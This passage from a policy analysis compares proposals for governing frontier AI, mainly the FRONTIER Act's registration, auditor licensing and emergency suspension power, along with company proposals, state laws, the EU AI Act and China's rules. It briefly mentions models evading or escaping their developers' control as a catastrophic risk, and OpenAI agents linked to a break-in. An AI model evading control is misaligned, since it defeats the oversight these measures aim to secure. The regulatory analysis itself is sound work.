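*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the task force's first official meeting, on 15 October. The task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models. It did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

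The task force's leaders had warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports or a failure to fix problems, but they did not specify a penalty. Developers might take the warning seriously anyway because they remember the export controls. The government would then again be relying on fear of what it might do instead of a written rule. One of the leaders, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system through which developers can warn the government early about break-ins and other failures. This would help any future licensing authority, which would need the same information.

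### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Congress could replace these informal arrangements with a law. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act*, whose text is dated 22 July 2026. The bill contains a filing requirement, a licence for auditors and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, but no licence for developers.

The filing requirement looks most like a licence. It covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, over the past three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Such a company could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a fee. A company that ignored the requirement would pay $10,000 a day. However, the statement only has to identify the company, its offices, its main owners and the people officials should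 contact. The bill lists no safety grounds for rejecting a statement, so the requirement is registration rather than licensing.

Developers would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, hire an outsider each year to check that they were following it, and publish a report on each new model no later than its release. They would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and normally send the government a summary of the risks from internal use every three months.

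The bill does require a licence for the private bodies that would assess the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. An applicant would have to show its independence from the AI industry and explain how it would test whether a developer's precautions were good enough. Once hired, it would report at least every six months. Each report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes to the final version before officials saw it.

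These rules address some of the worries about private certifiers. The government would have to withdraw an assessor's licence if models the assessor had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had found the problem, recommended a good enough remedy and been ignored. Assessors would therefore have a strong reason to report faults. But developers would still choose and hire their assessors. Assessors would also be immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so the threat of losing their licence would be the main check on careless work.

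Under the bill, a developer could release a model even if its assessor thought the precautions were inadequate. The developer would have to explain within 14 days what it planned to do about the assessor's recommendations. An assessor that believed the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

### The emergency power

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute by helping with a weapon, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A risk is "imminent" if it is present or impending.

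An order could apply only to particular users, purposes or ways of getting access, and could depend on whether the developer had certain safeguards. The Secretary might stop the public from using a model but let hospitals keep using it, or allow everyone to use it once the developer had fixed a filter. The government could limit scope in this way only during an emergency.

Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March. Normally the developer would first get a chance to fix the problem and respond, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too urgent. The developer would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would lapse by 15 April. If the Secretary replaced it with a final order just before then, that order would run for 90 days, until mid-July. Extending it would require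 a new finding based on the facts at that time.

No court could review the provisional order during its 45 days, except on a claim that the law was unconstitutional. The hearing would offer only limited protection, because the Secretary would appoint the hearing officer or make the decision personally. The developer could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise, and the court could overturn it only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or unlawful.

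This is still much better protection than Anthropic had in June. The government would have to give reasons, tell Congress within three days and publish any final order. The time limits would also stop officials from leaving a company in doubt for years.

The fine for breaking an order could reach $10 million a day for each violation. In the earlier example, a six-month lead was worth $12 billion to developer A. If the court counted one violation a day, the maximum fine for ignoring an order for six months would be about $1.8 billion, so the fine alone would not deter A. But anyone who deliberately broke the order could also go to prison for up to ten years, which managers would probably take more seriously.

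The definition of a frontier model could weaken the emergency power over time. Officials could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability keeps halving every eight months, as *Certified Safe* estimated, in two years a developer could match today's threshold model with about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations. The emergency power would not cover that developer's model, however dangerous it was. Congress could fix this by letting officials lower the threshold for models with specified dangerous abilities.

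The bill would also make its emergency procedure the only way for the president or anyone else in the executive branch to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other attempt. This might not have prevented the June restrictions on Anthropic, because the government could have argued that it was controlling exports for a different reason. A court would then have had to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

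### Who would have to act first?

Anthropic's draft bill uses the same limits of 50 people or $1 billion, but a judge would have to agree before the government could block a model's release or use. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could block the model first, and a judge would review the decision later.

This difference determines who is harmed by delay. If the judge took two weeks, a dangerous model would stay in use for two weeks under Anthropic's draft, and a harmless one would lose at least two weeks of sales under the FRONTIER Act. Since sales can recover but deaths from an attack are permanent, this favours letting the government act first in a real emergency, as long as an independent judge can review the decision soon afterwards. The FRONTIER Act's 45 days without ordinary court review seem too long, because a judge could look at the evidence in private within a week while the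 order remained in force.

Neither power would have helped much with the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its own agents until it was over, and the government can't order a developer to stop something the developer hasn't noticed.

AFP reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Besides letting the government go to court, the proposal includes compulsory testing, independent evaluation and a security programme.

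Senators were negotiating a bill of their own in September. The bill would legally require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The government could block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have and disagreed about who would run the safety tests. These details came from a Reuters report that relied on unnamed sources, and nobody had published a text by 14 September, so the final version could be quite different.

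OpenAI would make government testing compulsory but let the developer decide whether to release a model. However, one rule in its June blueprint would work somewhat like a licence. It would bar federal agencies from using frontier models that had not gone through a recognised safety evaluation, or from buying products that relied on them for sensitive work. A developer with an untested model would lose an important customer but could still sell to everyone else, so the rule would encourage testing without giving officials control over the whole market. It would do little about internal deployment, because a company does not need government customers to use a model in its own research.

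Representative Jayapal's charter framework, described earlier, goes further than any of these plans. It meets the tests for advance permission and limits on scope, but its terms of admission are weaker because Congress would decide whether to approve the largest companies.

By 16 October Congress had not passed a federal law on AI, and it was out of session until after the November elections. Bills already before it can still pass after the elections, but any that have not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. If the FRONTIER Act lapses, its supporters will have to reintroduce it and persuade a Congress with some new members.

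### What the states have done

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are the main state laws on frontier AI. They rely on disclosure and reporting, and none of them requires a developer to get state approval before releasing a model.

California has also considered private certification. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. A certified developer would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm its models caused. Certification would have been optional, so it was close to Ball's voluntary scheme and was not a licence.

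A federal law, the FRONTIER Act, could stop states from going further. It would bar them from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Its definition of audits includes any requirement related to catastrophic risk that developers get certification, registration or other approval before releasing a model, so California could not create its own safety licence. Because the Act refers to "new" duties, it is arguable whether it would affect laws that states have already passed.

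Anthropic's draft would override some state laws too, including California's. The company wrote in June that states should keep their full authority "absent a strong federal law". OpenAI also wants a single national framework, but would base it on what the three state laws have in common. One set of rules would be cheaper for developers, especially small ones. But a weak federal law that overrode stronger state laws could leave the public worse off, and Congress might take years to strengthen it.

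### Outside the United States

In Britain, developers cooperate with the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. OpenAI rightly cites such partnerships as evidence that developers already accept outside testing. The institute can warn a company about a danger, but it is not a regulator and can't stop the company from releasing the model.

The European Union has firmer powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if the developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need approval before release.

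Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can ask for information, evaluate a model, and request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the developer doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

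These fines are far larger than New York's, but they still might not deter a company that is racing its competitors. Developer A in the earlier example earned $20 billion a year, so its maximum fine would be $600 million, or 5% of what it gained from a six-month lead. Losing access to European customers could cost it much more. The Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market, so it places fewer restrictions on a model that a developer keeps for its own research.

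China has the system that works most like a licence. Under its interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, a company that wants to offer the public a service capable of influencing opinion or mobilising people must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. This is formally a registration, but in practice a company can't launch such a service until officials accept its application.

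China has not limited the number of companies that can offer generative AI services. The Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. Many are not frontier models, and one company can register several services. Still, China's experience shows that a government can require permission in advance and admit many competing providers.

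Part of the standard is public. Technical requirements published in 2024 call for a service to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. A regulator can run such a test quickly, which helps explain how it can deal with so many applicants. But the authorities are largely checking for political and other forbidden content, as the measures require services to uphold "core socialist values". Such a test provides little evidence about whether a model might escape its developer's control.

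The measures also don't apply to systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. A Chinese developer could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally without registering it. That is a large gap for a regulator worried about races between developers. China's system is evidence that officials can process many applications, but weaker evidence that they can supervise the most dangerous research.

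### The measures compared

None of these measures clearly passes all four tests. Those with the best rights of appeal generally don't require permission in advance, while those that require it offer weaker or less certain protection against an unfair refusal.

| Measure and status | Permission needed in advance? | Several developers admitted on published terms? | Limits on scope? | Independent appeal? |
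| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI (since eased) | In practice, for a few weeks | No published terms | Yes, on who could use the models | No clear route |
| Executive Order 14409 (signed 2 June 2026) | No | The test for covered models is secret | Early access for chosen partners, by agreement | Nothing to appeal formally |
| White House accord (voluntary) | No | Six companies signed public terms | No | Nothing to appeal |
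| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | No, only a filing | Yes | Only in an emergency | Yes, but only after a final order |
| Anthropic's draft (circulating in October) | No | No licence to apply for | Only if a judge agrees to block a release or use | A judge decides first |
| Senate draft (no text by mid-September) | Undecided, but officials could block a model | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, in a federal court |
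| OpenAI's blueprint (proposal) | No, but testing is compulsory | No licence to apply for | Only on use by federal agencies | No power to refuse a release |
| Jayapal's charters (not introduced by late November) | Yes | Partly, as Congress decides on the largest companies | Yes, whole industries are off limits | Unclear |
| California, New York and Illinois laws (passed) | No | No licence to apply for | No | No power to refuse a release |
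| EU AI Act (in force) | No, only notification | Yes | The Commission can seek to restrict or withdraw a model | Yes, in the EU's courts |
| China's interim measures (in force) | Yes, for many public services | Yes, with hundreds of services registered | On content, but not on markets | None in the measures themselves |
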